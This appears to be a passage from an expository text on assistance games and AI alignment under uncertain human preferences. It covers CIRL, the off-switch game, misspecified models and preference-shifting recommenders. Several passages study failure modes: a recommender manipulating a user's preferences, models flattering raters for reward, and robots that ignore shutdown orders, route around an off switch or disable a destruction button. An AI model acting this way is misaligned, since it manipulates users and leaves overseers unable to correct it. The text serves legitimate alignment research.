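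In simulations, a recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement pushed nearly everyone towards the same preferences. By the researchers' measure, it scored 35 per cent worse than one that considered only the next click, and that one scored 40 per cent worse than one trained to stay close to the natural shifts. The learned model predicted the changes almost as well as a model that knew the true dynamics, but the researchers had no real users to test it on. They also warn that the measure penalises every departure from the baseline, including changes that users would welcome.

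Even a perfect model of how a helper influences a person doesn't settle which version of that person's preferences the helper should serve. Carroll, Foote and colleagues study this question with a dynamic-reward model in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). At each step, the world has a state s and the person has a cognitive state θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and moods. The helper's action a can change both, with probabilities P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a). Each θ has its own reward function, so the same action can be good according to one version of the person and bad according to another.

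Suppose the colleague values tea at 2 a day and soup at nothing. One bowl of soup would permanently change these values to 3 a day for soup and nothing for tea. The helper must choose between five days of tea and five days of soup.

| Preferences used to judge each day | Tea for five days | Soup for five days |
|---|---|---|
| Those the colleague has on that day | 10 | 12 |
| Those the colleague had at the start | 10 | 0 |
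| Those the colleague has at the end | 10 | 15 |

The helper knows everything about the colleague in this example, so better inference would not settle the matter. The comparison also requires 2 and 3 to be on the same scale, and the colleague's behaviour may not reveal that scale.

The argument for judging each day by that day's preferences is that the person who eats the soup should judge it, but this standard also rewards the helper for replacing preferences that are hard to satisfy with easier ones. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, whom a recommender can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob's original self values the first exposure at −100, but his later self values each further exposure at 100, so turning him becomes worthwhile within three steps. They prove a similar result for a broad class of cases where a person can change permanently between two sets of preferences.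 A helper that plans far enough ahead will cause the change if the long-run average reward after it is higher than the best available without it.

Planning over a shorter period prevents this in some cases but not others. In the kitchen, a helper that plans only two days ahead would serve tea, since two days of tea are worth 4 and two days of soup only 3. But clickbait brings an immediate reward and damages trust later, so a recommender that plans only one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further ahead will not.

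Judging everything by the person's original preferences can trap people, even though it seems safer. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the system learns his preferences, the system will keep him believing in them, even if he later begins to have doubts. This standard can also lead a helper to change the person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would be unhappy as a poet and dislike the life. A helper that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

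One reason to use a person's final preferences is that people often understand an experience better when it is over. But this standard also gives the helper the most freedom to manipulate, because the person's earlier objections no longer count. Carroll and colleagues suggest that training language models on people's ratings resembles this standard. A rater judges an answer after reading it, so a model can earn a higher rating by flattering or misleading the rater as well as by improving the answer.

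One compromise is for the helper to judge its actions by the preferences the person would have developed without it, but then it gets no credit for helping the person improve on them. A designer could forbid the helper to influence how the person's preferences develop, but that would rule out most of what a teacher or therapist does. The designer could also declare one set of preferences correct, but then people would dispute the designer's choice instead.

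Their own proposal allows influence only if every version of the person that the helper could bring about considers the result at least as good as the helper doing nothing. Suppose a colleague would make tea worth 1 a day if left alone. Serving tea passes the test, because the tea lover gains and the soup lover loses nothing. Serving soup fails, because the tea lover would have been better off without the helper. In Bob's case, though, only doing nothing passes, and the same may be true whenever a person's possible selves disagree sharply.

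We cannot tell from the numbers alone which standard is right. The same structure that describes Bob could describe someone who hates practising the piano at first and comes to love it, and many people would approve of a helper that encouraged the practice. Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no general definition of the best action when preferences change. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another acceptably without one.

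### Learning to help while preferences change

A helper may be able to learn to cooperate with someone whose preferences keep changing. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an assistance game that lasts T rounds. In each round, the person learns their current preference and acts, and then the helper responds. The shared reward depends on both actions and that round's preference.

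The researchers compare the pair's total reward with that of the best fixed code in hindsight. A code specifies which action the person takes for each preference and how the helper responds to each action. If the sequence of preferences is fixed before play begins, the pair can efficiently learn to earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best code would have earned, minus a shortfall that becomes negligible per round. The upper bound on the total shortfall grows roughly as T to the power 3/4, where T is the number of rounds, so the bound per round halves when the game is 16 times as long. If the two share a way of translating sequences of actions into policies from the start, the bound on the total grows roughly as the square root of T, so a game four times as long halves the bound per round. No efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture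 in complexity theory is false.

The preferences in such a sequence can change in every round and in any order, but they must not depend on what the person and the helper do. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that learning can fail if an adversary picks each new preference based on the history of play.

The kitchen example shows why. Suppose the colleague wants tea, soup or salad and can signal only by going to the kettle or the fridge. The pair scores 1 if the helper guesses the goal and 0 if not. Whatever goals come up, the rarest goal accounts for at most a third of the rounds, so a code that gives each of the other two goals its own signal would have scored an average of at least 2/3 per round.

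The adversary can always find a goal that the helper will guess with probability at most 1/2. The helper can exceed that probability only if some signal leads it to guess the goal more than half the time. Each signal can do this for at most one goal, so with two signals and three goals, there is always a goal left for the adversary to pick. The pair therefore scores at least 1/6 less per round on average than the best code, however long they play. This gap is measured against the best code's full score. If the pair only has to match 63 per cent of that score, the same argument gives a lasting gap once there are five goals and four signals.

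Ordinary influence lies between these two cases. A colleague who acquires a taste for soup is responding to the helper, so the positive result does not apply, but the colleague isn't choosing new tastes to defeat the helper. The positive result also requires that the helper sees the reward after each round, which the kitchen helper does not, and that the person follows a particular learning method. In that result, each round is scored by the preference held in that round. The same standard rewarded the recommender for changing Bob, but it creates no such incentive when the sequence is fixed in advance, because the helper cannot alter what the person will want.

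## Deciding how to act when the other agent's goals are uncertain

The simplest way to act on a distribution over preferences is to pick the action with the highest expected value. The kitchen helper works out how good each action would be for each goal the colleague might have, then averages these values, weighted by the goals' probabilities. Boiling water is worth 10 if the colleague wants tea, 4 if they want soup and −2 if they want salad. Fetching vegetables is worth −2, 4 and 10 for the same three goals. The helper can also ask the colleague what they want and then take the better action, but this interrupts them, which subtracts 2 from the value.

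| Helper's action | Tea | Soup | Salad | Average, uniform belief | Average, belief of 0.734, 0.238 and 0.028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boil water | 10 | 4 | −2 | 4 | 8.23 |
| Fetch vegetables | −2 | 4 | 10 | 4 | −0.23 |
| Ask, then act | 8 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 6.57 |

The last column uses the belief that the helper formed from ten remembered visits and one trip to the kettle. The helper should ask under a uniform belief but boil water under this better-informed one. Both results assume that the values for the three goals are on the same scale.

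The value of information is how much an answer would raise the helper's average payoff, ignoring any loss from asking. With a uniform belief, an answer would raise the average from 4 to 8, so asking is worthwhile even if it lowers the payoff by 2. With the other belief, an answer is worth only 0.34, because it would change what the helper does only if the colleague wanted salad, which has a probability of 0.028 and would bring a gain of 12. In this example, asking is worthwhile only if tea and salad each have a probability above 1/6. If the colleague is equally likely to want tea or soup and certainly doesn't want salad, the helper should boil water without asking.

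Watching the colleague's first move before acting may be better than asking. A helper with a uniform belief who does this will average 7.05 minus any loss from the delay, which is better than asking if that loss is less than 1.05.

If an agent cannot learn anything more about the reward function, it can replace the distribution with an averaged reward function and behave exactly the same way, as Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Off-Switch Game*. A kitchen helper that did this with a uniform belief would value both actions at 4 and see no benefit in asking a question. The helper needs the full distribution only if it can still learn more about the reward function before it acts.

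### Actions that make the other agent reveal its goal

A helper can also steer the other agent towards a choice that reveals its goal. Ghose and colleagues' 2026 cooking robot looks for such choices. For each situation, it predicts what the person would do next under each goal, then adds up how much the predictions differ between each pair of goals. Ghose and colleagues call a situation with a high total a critical decision point.

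The robot looks four turns ahead, considering the five most likely actions at each turn. Like their 2025 robot, it does the steps that many recipes share and leaves the person the steps that reveal which recipe they're making. If the dish could be a salad or a stew, for example, the person has to show which by putting the kale in a bowl or a pan.

In simulations with 30 recipes, a dish took 18.7 steps on average if nobody did anything unnecessary. The table shows how many steps each method added.

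| Method | Extra steps |
|---|---|
| Critical decision points, using the history of actions | 0.70 |
| Choosing actions expected to change the robot's beliefs most | 7.02 |
| Critical decision points, ignoring the history | 9.46 |
| Updating on the person's actions and helping with the likeliest dish | 11.0 |

The robot usually stopped making wrong guesses about halfway through. When it considered only how generally useful its actions were, it still guessed well but wasted steps by putting off actions specific to one dish. The researchers also tried two recipes on a physical robot, with one researcher as the cook. Their method added one step in one recipe and three in the other, while the other methods added between seven and ten.

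The same idea works against an opponent. In a game of hide-and-seek, a robot seeker let the hider see it, which made the hider try to evade it. The seeker then moved out of sight and watched which way the hider went at a point where its possible routes split. With physical robots, this seeker caught the hider in 27 steps on average. A seeker that explored at random took 39 steps longer, and one that only tried to get closer took 24 steps longer. A researcher steered the hider along one of the routes in the seeker's model, so the hider never changed its plan to mislead the seeker.

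A choice can reveal more about the goal but be less useful to the helper. Suppose the kitchen had three counters, one each for tea, soup and salad, and the right counter was worth 2 to the colleague and the others 0. With beta = 1, the colleague would go to the right counter with probability 0.787. The total disagreement between goals would be 2.04, compared with 1.52 for the choice between kettle and fridge. But a helper that waited for the first move would average 6.72, compared with 7.05 in the original kitchen. The helper needs to distinguish tea from salad, and it does this less well with three counters because someone who wants tea could now go to either of two wrong counters.

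### Assistance games

An assistance game combines learning, helping and being helped in a single problem. Alan Fern and colleagues (2014) studied helpers that must infer a person's hidden goals, but treated the person as part of the environment. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) made the person a second player. The game starts by drawing a state and a preference parameter θ from a distribution that both players know, but only the person sees θ. At each step both players act, and both receive the reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, the two actions and θ.

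Because the players share a reward, the person has a reason to teach the robot. In one example, a paperclip is worth θ, a number between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the prior is uniform. A person who ignores the robot makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot learns only that θ is above 0.5, estimates it at 0.75 and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. The pair can do better by agreeing that one paperclip and one staple means θ is near 0.5. The person's items are then worth 0.04 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50.

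Two-player games with private information are usually very hard to solve, because each player's best action may depend on everything that player has seen. Here the only private information is θ. The players can therefore imagine a coordinator who doesn't know θ and gives both of them instructions. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes each instruction as a rule that gives the person an action for every value of θ, together with a single action for the robot. The coordinator's problem is a single-agent POMDP whose hidden state consists of the world state and θ.

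Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that any pair of strategies in the game has an equivalent in the coordinator's problem. It follows that there is a best pair of strategies in which the robot's action depends only on the current state and its posterior over θ. If two different mornings lead to the same kitchen and the same posterior, the helper can do the same thing on both.

The coordinator's problem can still be large. With two places to go, the colleague has 2³ = 8 possible rules if there are three goals, and more than a million if there are 20. The helper also has to know which rule the colleague is following, but a helper working with a stranger has had no chance to agree on one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac note that the update after an action depends on the person's whole policy, including what they would have done if they had wanted something else.

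### More than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals

Earlier studies of assistance games used fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a version in Minecraft, in which an assistant that can't see the plan helps a person build a house. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each containing one of ten kinds of block, including air. This allows more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, far too many to store a probability for each.

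The assistant instead uses a neural network that takes the history of the game as input and outputs the probability of each kind of block in each cell, 11,000 numbers in all. These probabilities are enough to calculate the expected reward of placing a block, because each correct block earns 1 and each incorrect block loses 1. If a block has probability p of being correct, placing it earns 2p − 1 on average, which is positive when p is above a half.

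The predicted probabilities for each cell don't record how cells depend on one another. If a roof is equally likely to be all stone or all wood, each cell has a 50% probability of being stone and a 50% probability of being wood, which fits a chequered roof just as well. However, the network makes new predictions from the whole history after each action, so one stone block can change its predictions for the rest of the roof. In one game, the assistant built the walls too high. When the person removed one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the others.

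The network also predicts what the person will do next. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, uses both sets of predictions to compare possible sequences of actions. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried a standard reinforcement learning method, which had to use a single reward signal to learn both to predict the house and to help build it. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to place almost none. Even with several improvements, it built 7 per cent of the house, compared with 27 per cent for AssistanceZero under the same conditions.

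Training also required a model of how people build. A model based on a rule close to softmax finished 79 per cent of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25 per cent, and it predicted their individual actions poorly. The researchers therefore combined planning with imitation of five people's recorded building sessions, and the resulting model finished 26 per cent in the same time. With this simulated builder, AssistanceZero cut the number of actions the builder needed from 245 to 179, while an assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper cut it only to 241.

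Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for an expert human helper. The assistant had not seen the test houses, but they came from the same collection as the training houses, so its prior suited them. A player with very different taste in architecture would be a harder test. The researchers suggest training chat assistants in a similar way, with written task descriptions as the possible goals and a language model playing the user, but they did not test this.

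### Why uncertainty gives a reason to accept correction

Suppose the kitchen helper is about to pour away yesterday's soup to free the pot. This is worth 10 if the colleague has finished with the soup and −10 if they were saving it for lunch. The helper thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the colleague has finished with it, so pouring it away has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2, while doing nothing is worth 0. If the helper instead announces its plan and lets the colleague veto it, it pours the soup away only if the colleague has finished with it. The expected value is then 0.6 × 10 = 6, so letting the colleague veto the plan is worth 4 to the helper.

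Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this argument in the off-switch game. A robot can switch itself off, act at once (which may involve disabling its off switch), or announce its plan and wait for a person to decide whether to switch it off. They prove that if the person always makes the right decision, waiting is never worse than the other two choices, and is better if the robot thinks its plan could turn out either good or bad. The robot learns from the person's decision whether the plan is good. It would learn nothing from a random power cut, so the argument gives it no reason to accept one.

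The argument for deferring is weaker if the person makes mistakes. If the colleague gives the wrong answer with probability e, letting them decide about the soup is worth 6 − 10e, which is more than 2 only if e is below 0.4. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, and the helper thinks its plan is probably good, it should defer only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the plan is to be bad. A helper that is 99 per cent sure its plan is good will therefore ignore a colleague who makes mistakes 2 per cent of the time. Ignoring the person is sometimes right. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

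*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a person who first communicates a preference to the robot, and reaches a similar conclusion. If the person is only partly rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain what the person wants. But *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) warns that too much uncertainty makes a robot useless, because it will keep stopping to check. If each check lowers the payoff by 2 and the colleague is never wrong, the kitchen helper should stop checking once it is more than 80 per cent sure that the soup can go.

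### When the helper is wrong about its own uncertainty

These results assume that the helper's probabilities are right. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when they aren't. CIRL, short for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for an assistance game. In the paper's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The robot doesn't know θ, but a person who does can recommend an action. In one case in ten, a programming error has reversed a sign, and the robot values the risky action at 2 + 52θ.

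The faulty robot values the risky action at either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes that action whatever the person recommends. If θ is 1, the action loses 50. This happens in 5 per cent of cases and lowers the overall average by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the person cannot achieve a positive average with any set of recommendations. An off switch along the way doesn't help, because the robot values carrying on at 2 or 54 and stopping at 0.

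The faulty robot is uncertain about θ, but every hypothesis it considers favours the risky action, so it dismisses an order to stop as a mistake. Carey notes that a wrong prior could cause the same problem. If the colleague is saving the soup but the helper gives this a probability of only 0.001, the helper will overrule anyone who makes mistakes more than one time in a thousand.

One reply is to give the robot a broader prior, so that it always considers some hypothesis under which its plan is bad. Carey objects that the robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter. The robot could not reason exactly over so many possibilities, and its designers could make mistakes in the shortcuts they used instead.

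Another reply is to program the robot to stop whenever it is ordered to, whatever it believes. This works in Carey's game. The person recommends the safe action and orders the robot to stop if it takes the risky one. The result is 1 when the robot works properly and 0 when it is faulty, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can reach its goal by a route where the switch doesn't work, it will take that route.

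A designer could try to remove the robot's incentive to resist shutdown by changing its reward. If shutting down earns a large reward, even a robot that works properly will shut itself down, and the person gains nothing. If shutting down earns exactly what the robot would have expected from carrying on, the robot has no reason to resist once it reaches the switch. But it will avoid reaching the switch if that gains it even slightly more, for example because it can use the switch's parts for something else.

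In 2017, Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed that a robot obey every order for a trial period while checking how well its model predicts those orders. Carey replies that such a check protects people only from the errors it can detect.

Carey's figures for the size and frequency of the error are only illustrative, so they don't show how often a real system would fail like this. They also don't contradict the off-switch theorem, which assumes correct probabilities. But that assumption is least likely to hold when something has gone wrong with the system, which is when people most need an off switch. Carey therefore recommends looking for designs whose safety depends on one small, thoroughly checked component rather than on the whole prior.

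### Worst cases and harm

When a helper's probabilities may be unreliable, it can use a decision rule that depends on them less. *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen et al., 2021) studies an agent that has its own task but shares its environment with others. The agent has a distribution P(V) over value functions, each of which measures how well others could do from the state the agent leaves behind. When the agent finishes, it adds one of three scores, multiplied by a "caring coefficient", to its own reward. Here s₀ is the starting state and s′ is the final state.

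Average: sum over V of P(V) × V(s′)

Worst case: the lowest V(s′) among all V with P(V) > 0

Penalise only harm: sum over V of P(V) × min(V(s′), V(s₀))

With the third score, the agent loses reward for leaving others worse off than they were at the start, but gains nothing for leaving them better off.

Suppose the kitchen helper wants hot water to wash a pan, values having it at 1, and has a caring coefficient of 1. Leaving the kitchen alone is worth 0 to everyone. The table uses the belief with probabilities of 0.734 for tea, 0.238 for soup and 0.028 for salad.

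| Rule | Boil water | Fetch vegetables | Leave the kitchen alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 9.23 | −0.23 | 0 |
| Worst case | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Penalise only harm | 0.94 | −1.47 | 0 |

The average rule favours boiling water mainly because the colleague probably wants tea. The harm rule favours it only because the helper wants hot water and is unlikely to upset anyone. The worst-case rule forbids it, and would do so even if the probability of salad fell to one in a million. The worst-case rule is therefore robust to errors in the probabilities, but very sensitive to which hypotheses are listed. If the designer adds the hypothesis that the colleague detests steam, that hypothesis alone can determine the choice, however unlikely it is.

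Alamdari and colleagues illustrate the difference with agents who take turns playing with a doll. Under the average rule, the first agent leaves the doll close to most of the others. Under the worst-case rule, it leaves the doll where the furthest agent's walk is as short as possible. Under the harm rule, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make things worse for one of the others.

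The caring coefficient matters as much as the choice of rule. In another test, two agents share a workshop with a single key, and each step lowers an agent's score by 1. If the first agent doesn't care about the second, it leaves with the key, and they score −24 and −123 respectively. Returning the key would take the first agent one more step and raise the second agent's score by 90, so the first agent returns it once its coefficient is above 1/90, and the scores become −25 and −33. With a coefficient above 1, the first agent lets the second use the key first. The scores are then −33 and −25, so the total is unchanged.

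The distribution can represent many people or one person with unknown preferences. If it represents both at once, the agent can't distinguish a 10 per cent chance of upsetting one colleague from the certainty of upsetting one colleague in ten. Alamdari and colleagues therefore also describe a version with a separate distribution and caring coefficient for each person. They acknowledge that they don't explain how to obtain a realistic distribution, or how to compare people whose rewards are on different scales. The agent may also put off finishing its task, because any harm reduces its reward only at the end.

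### Keeping people's options open

*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that cooks in a student kitchen. The robot may not know what the students value, but it can still avoid finishing the milk. One of the paper's rules replaces value functions with a distribution over tasks that other people might want to start. If the distribution is uniform, the robot earns more reward the more tasks remain possible.

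Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, go further and give the robot no beliefs at all about what people actually want. It considers a wide set of possible goals and tries to preserve or increase people's power to reach them. The robot still needs a model of how a person would act if they had each goal. One person's power, in bits, is

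log₂ of the sum over goals of (probability of reaching the goal)^ζ

Here ζ is a number above 1, usually 2. With ζ = 2, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power, while someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible results in all, has log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits. The formula therefore gives a higher value when people have options they can rely on.

In a small grid world, a person stood behind a locked door, and the robot treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without guessing where the person wanted to go. In their 2026 follow-up paper, Heitzig and Potham prove that such a robot would also avoid offering too many options to a person who makes mistakes. For someone who follows the softmax rule with beta = 2, it would offer about six options.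 If people gave the wrong order 10 per cent of the time, it would ask for confirmation once before obeying, provided they were patient enough.

However, the robot would not always accept being switched off. For most settings, it would let people pause it but would disable a button that destroyed it, because pressing that button would permanently deprive people of its help. A robot with no beliefs about what people want cannot treat the press of that button as evidence that they would be better off without it.

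The list of possible goals has much the same effect as a prior, because the sum in the formula equals the number of goals times the average over a uniform distribution on the list. In the kitchen, suppose boiling water gives the colleague a 0.9 chance of getting tea or soup, whichever they want, and a 0.5 chance of getting salad. Fetching vegetables gives them a 0.9 chance of getting salad or soup and a 0.5 chance of getting tea. With ζ = 2, the sum is 0.81 + 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.87 for both actions, so the helper has no reason to prefer one. If the designer lists green tea and black tea separately, the sum becomes 2.68 for boiling water and 2.12 for fetching vegetables. The helper will then tend to boil water, just as listing three kinds of soup shifted the uniform prior towards soup.

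Unlike an ordinary prior, this one never changes. A colleague could drink tea every day for a year, and the helper would still weight tea and salad equally. This protects the colleague from mistaken inferences and leaves them free to change their mind, but it makes the helper less useful to someone with settled habits. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a bad choice of possible goals could cause failures. They suggest a compromise in which the helper starts by weighting every goal equally and updates the weights as it watches people. This would again require a likelihood, and the helper would again risk drawing the wrong conclusions from what people do.

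### When interests conflict

An agent may also have to decide whether to trust someone who is not trying to help it. Suppose two colleagues each choose whether to stay and clean the kitchen. Each gets 4 if both clean, 1 if neither does, 0 for cleaning alone and 3 for leaving while the other cleans. If the first colleague thinks the second will clean with probability q, cleaning is worth 4q on average and leaving is worth 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q, so cleaning is better only if q is above 1/2. Under the worst-case rule, the first colleague would always leave, because cleaning could yield 0 and leaving yields at least 1.

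Knowing what the other person wants may not be enough to decide how to act. Suppose the first colleague thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the second has the same payoffs and a 0.4 probability that the second always leaves. Someone with the same payoffs will clean only if they expect company. The first colleague should therefore clean only if a second colleague with the same payoffs would clean with probability above 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83. Two people who would both rather clean together can end up leaving because each doubts that the other will stay.

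If the two meet repeatedly, what one does in one round affects what the other believes in the next. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Swapping two of the payoffs turns the kitchen game into a prisoner's dilemma, with joint cooperation now worth 3 and defecting on a cooperator worth 4. If the players know how many rounds there are, the standard argument is that both will defect in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

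In 1982, David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed that a little uncertainty about the other player can make this argument fail. Suppose Ann assigns a probability of 0.05 to Ben playing tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying her previous move. Even if Ben would otherwise defect from the start, Ann can test him by cooperating until he defects and then defecting for good. Compared with always defecting, her payoff is 1 lower if he is an ordinary player and 2N − 3 higher if he plays tit-for-tat, where N is the number of rounds. The test therefore raises her expected payoff if there are more than 11 rounds.

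If Ben is an ordinary player, he now has a reason to act as if he plays tit-for-tat. If he defects, Ann will know that he doesn't, and both will defect from then on. With ten rounds left, defecting at once would earn him 4 + 9 × 1 = 13, while cooperating until the last round and then defecting would earn 9 × 3 + 4 = 31 if Ann kept cooperating. Near the end, he gains less by pretending, and cooperation breaks down. Kreps and his colleagues proved that the number of rounds with any defection has an upper limit, which depends on the payoffs and the prior probability of tit-for-tat but not on the length of the game. In a long enough game, the players therefore cooperate in almost every round.

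As long as both kinds of Ben would cooperate, Ann learns nothing about which kind he is. After fifty rounds of cooperation, she can predict his next move well without knowing why he makes it, and the probability that he plays tit-for-tat is still 0.05.

The result depends on which unusual type the players consider possible. In 1986, Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin showed that a small prior probability of a suitably chosen unusual type can support almost any outcome of a long game that gives each player more than they could guarantee on their own. If Ann's list contained a different unusual type instead of the tit-for-tat player, with the same 5 per cent probability, she and Ben might settle into a very different pattern of play.

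## Detecting that the model of the other agent is wrong

Suppose the colleague has only come to wash up, and there are dirty cups beside the kettle and on top of the fridge. The colleague fetches and washes one cup per trip for twenty trips, alternating between the two places and starting at the kettle. The helper, which considers only tea, soup and salad as possible goals, updates its probabilities after every trip. By the end it gives soup a probability of 0.9997.

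The confidence comes from the rescaling step in Bayes' rule, which makes the three probabilities sum to 1 however badly all three goals fit the observed behaviour. Soup gets most of the probability because tea and salad each imply a strong preference for one place and so fit worse.

The total before rescaling is a better measure of fit, because it is the probability that the whole model assigned to what happened. But a small total does not prove that the model is wrong. Someone who wanted soup would choose each place half the time, so every sequence of twenty trips, including the alternating one, has a probability of about one in a million. To notice the pattern, the helper has to pick a feature of the sequence, such as how often the person changes places, and work out how unusual it is. A soup lover would change places on about half of the nineteen trips after the first, and the chance of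 changing on all nineteen is 1 in 524,288.

### Comparing predictions with actions

The most direct check is to write down a prediction before each trip and compare it with what the colleague does. Suppose a colleague who wants tea, with a beta of 1, goes to the kettle 88 times in 100. A helper that assumes a beta of 3 expects far fewer slips from a tea drinker, so the twelve trips to the fridge lead it to give soup a probability of 0.95. It then predicts a trip to the kettle with probability 0.53, far below the actual rate of 0.88. The mismatch comes from the wrong beta, since the true goal was on the helper's list.

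A calibration check does this systematically. For example, the helper collects all the occasions when it gave the kettle a probability of about 0.7 and checks whether the colleague went there about 70 per cent of the time. This would detect the wrong beta but not the washing-up, because once the helper has settled on soup, it predicts the kettle with probability 0.5, and the colleague does go there half the time.

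The helper also needs to observe behaviour that can reveal its mistake. If all the dirty cups were beside the kettle, the colleague would go there every time, and after ten trips the helper would give tea a probability of 0.997. A real tea drinker would make the same ten trips with probability 0.28, so the trips would not look unusual. The helper could find its mistake only by watching something else, such as whether the colleague ever fills the kettle.

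Another check is to repeat the calculation with different priors and see whether the decision changes. The table shows the results after one trip to the kettle, using the values from the earlier choice between boiling water, fetching vegetables and asking.

| Prior for tea, soup and salad | Posterior for tea | Boil water | Fetch vegetables | Ask, then act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.587 | 7.05 | 0.95 | 6.00 |
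| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.352 | 5.83 | 2.17 | 4.40 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | 0.324 | 4.10 | 3.90 | 5.79 |

The helper should boil water under either of the first two priors, so it doesn't need to decide which is right. If it considers the third plausible, it should ask. In repeated games the comparison has to cover later rounds too, since Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy found that priors affected long-run payoffs even after the program had identified its opponent. The comparison cannot detect a missing goal such as washing up, because all three priors give it a probability of zero.

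### Treating beta as confidence in the model

So far, beta has measured how reliably the colleague picks the best action. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, use it to measure how well a robot's model explains a person's behaviour. If somebody walking towards a door steps round a puddle that isn't in the robot's model, the detour looks like a mistake. A robot that updates beta as it watches will lower beta, and its predictions of where the person will go will then spread over more of the room.

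The robot is a small drone that has to cross a room where a person is walking. It keeps a probability for each of about ten values of beta. Between observations, it moves these probabilities slightly back towards uniform, so that old evidence counts for less. It rejects any point on its route where its predictions give more than a 1 per cent chance of collision.

The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone, comparing the adaptive version with versions that fixed beta at 0.05 or 10. When people walked straight to a goal on the drone's list, all three did about equally well. When people avoided a coffee spill missing from the drone's map, the adaptive drone generally kept further away from them and arrived sooner than the other two. When people headed for a goal that was not on the list, all three kept a similar distance, but the adaptive drone was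 several seconds faster. Because the walks were recorded, the people could not react to the drone as they might in a real room.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) applies the same idea to preferences. The robot holds a joint distribution over beta and the weights a person puts on several features. If beta is probably low for all weights, the robot infers that its model doesn't explain the person's behaviour, and it can stop and ask.

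In one test, twelve people guided a robot arm carrying a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's model had three features: efficient movement, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. When the researchers asked people to avoid the laptop, the robot inferred the right weights with a high beta from ten of the twelve demonstrations. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which was not one of its features, the robot generally spread its probability over all the weights at the lowest values of beta. But some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot inferred from one of these alone that the person cared about the laptop. When it combined all twelve demonstrations, its confidence was low again.

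People can also correct a robot by pushing it while it works. Bobu and colleagues then estimate beta as

k / (2λ(|u|² − |u*|²))

Here u is the person's push, u* is the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is the weight on effort. Suppose the robot knows only about the cup's height above the table. A straight downward push lowers the cup efficiently, so beta is high. A push meant to keep the cup upright may also lower it a little, but very inefficiently, so beta is low. In the researchers' example, a robot with a fixed beta wrongly learned from such pushes to change its height, and its path began to oscillate. The robot that estimated beta avoided this error and mostly kept to its plan, but it still did not know that the person wanted the cup upright.

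Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can mistake a missing feature for ordinary noise, especially when its hypothesis set is so large that some hypothesis fits almost any single input. The washing-up colleague causes this problem even when the list of hypotheses is short. Suppose the helper starts with equal probabilities for betas of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 3. After the twenty alternating trips, the lowest beta has a probability of 0.86 if the goal is tea or salad. But beta makes no difference to a soup lover's choices, so if the goal is soup, the four values are still equally likely. Soup is the most probable goal, at 0.76, and the helper never finds that beta is low under every goal.

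### Finding which preference is unclear

The robot can't tell from a low beta which part of its model has failed. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) therefore gives each feature its own beta. The probability of a path is proportional to exp(the sum of βᵢ × θᵢ × φᵢ), where φᵢ is the amount of feature i along the path, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how carefully the person attended to it while demonstrating. If either θᵢ or βᵢ is zero, feature i has no effect on the probability, so the robot can't tell from the demonstrations alone whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy keeping the cup upright to think about it.

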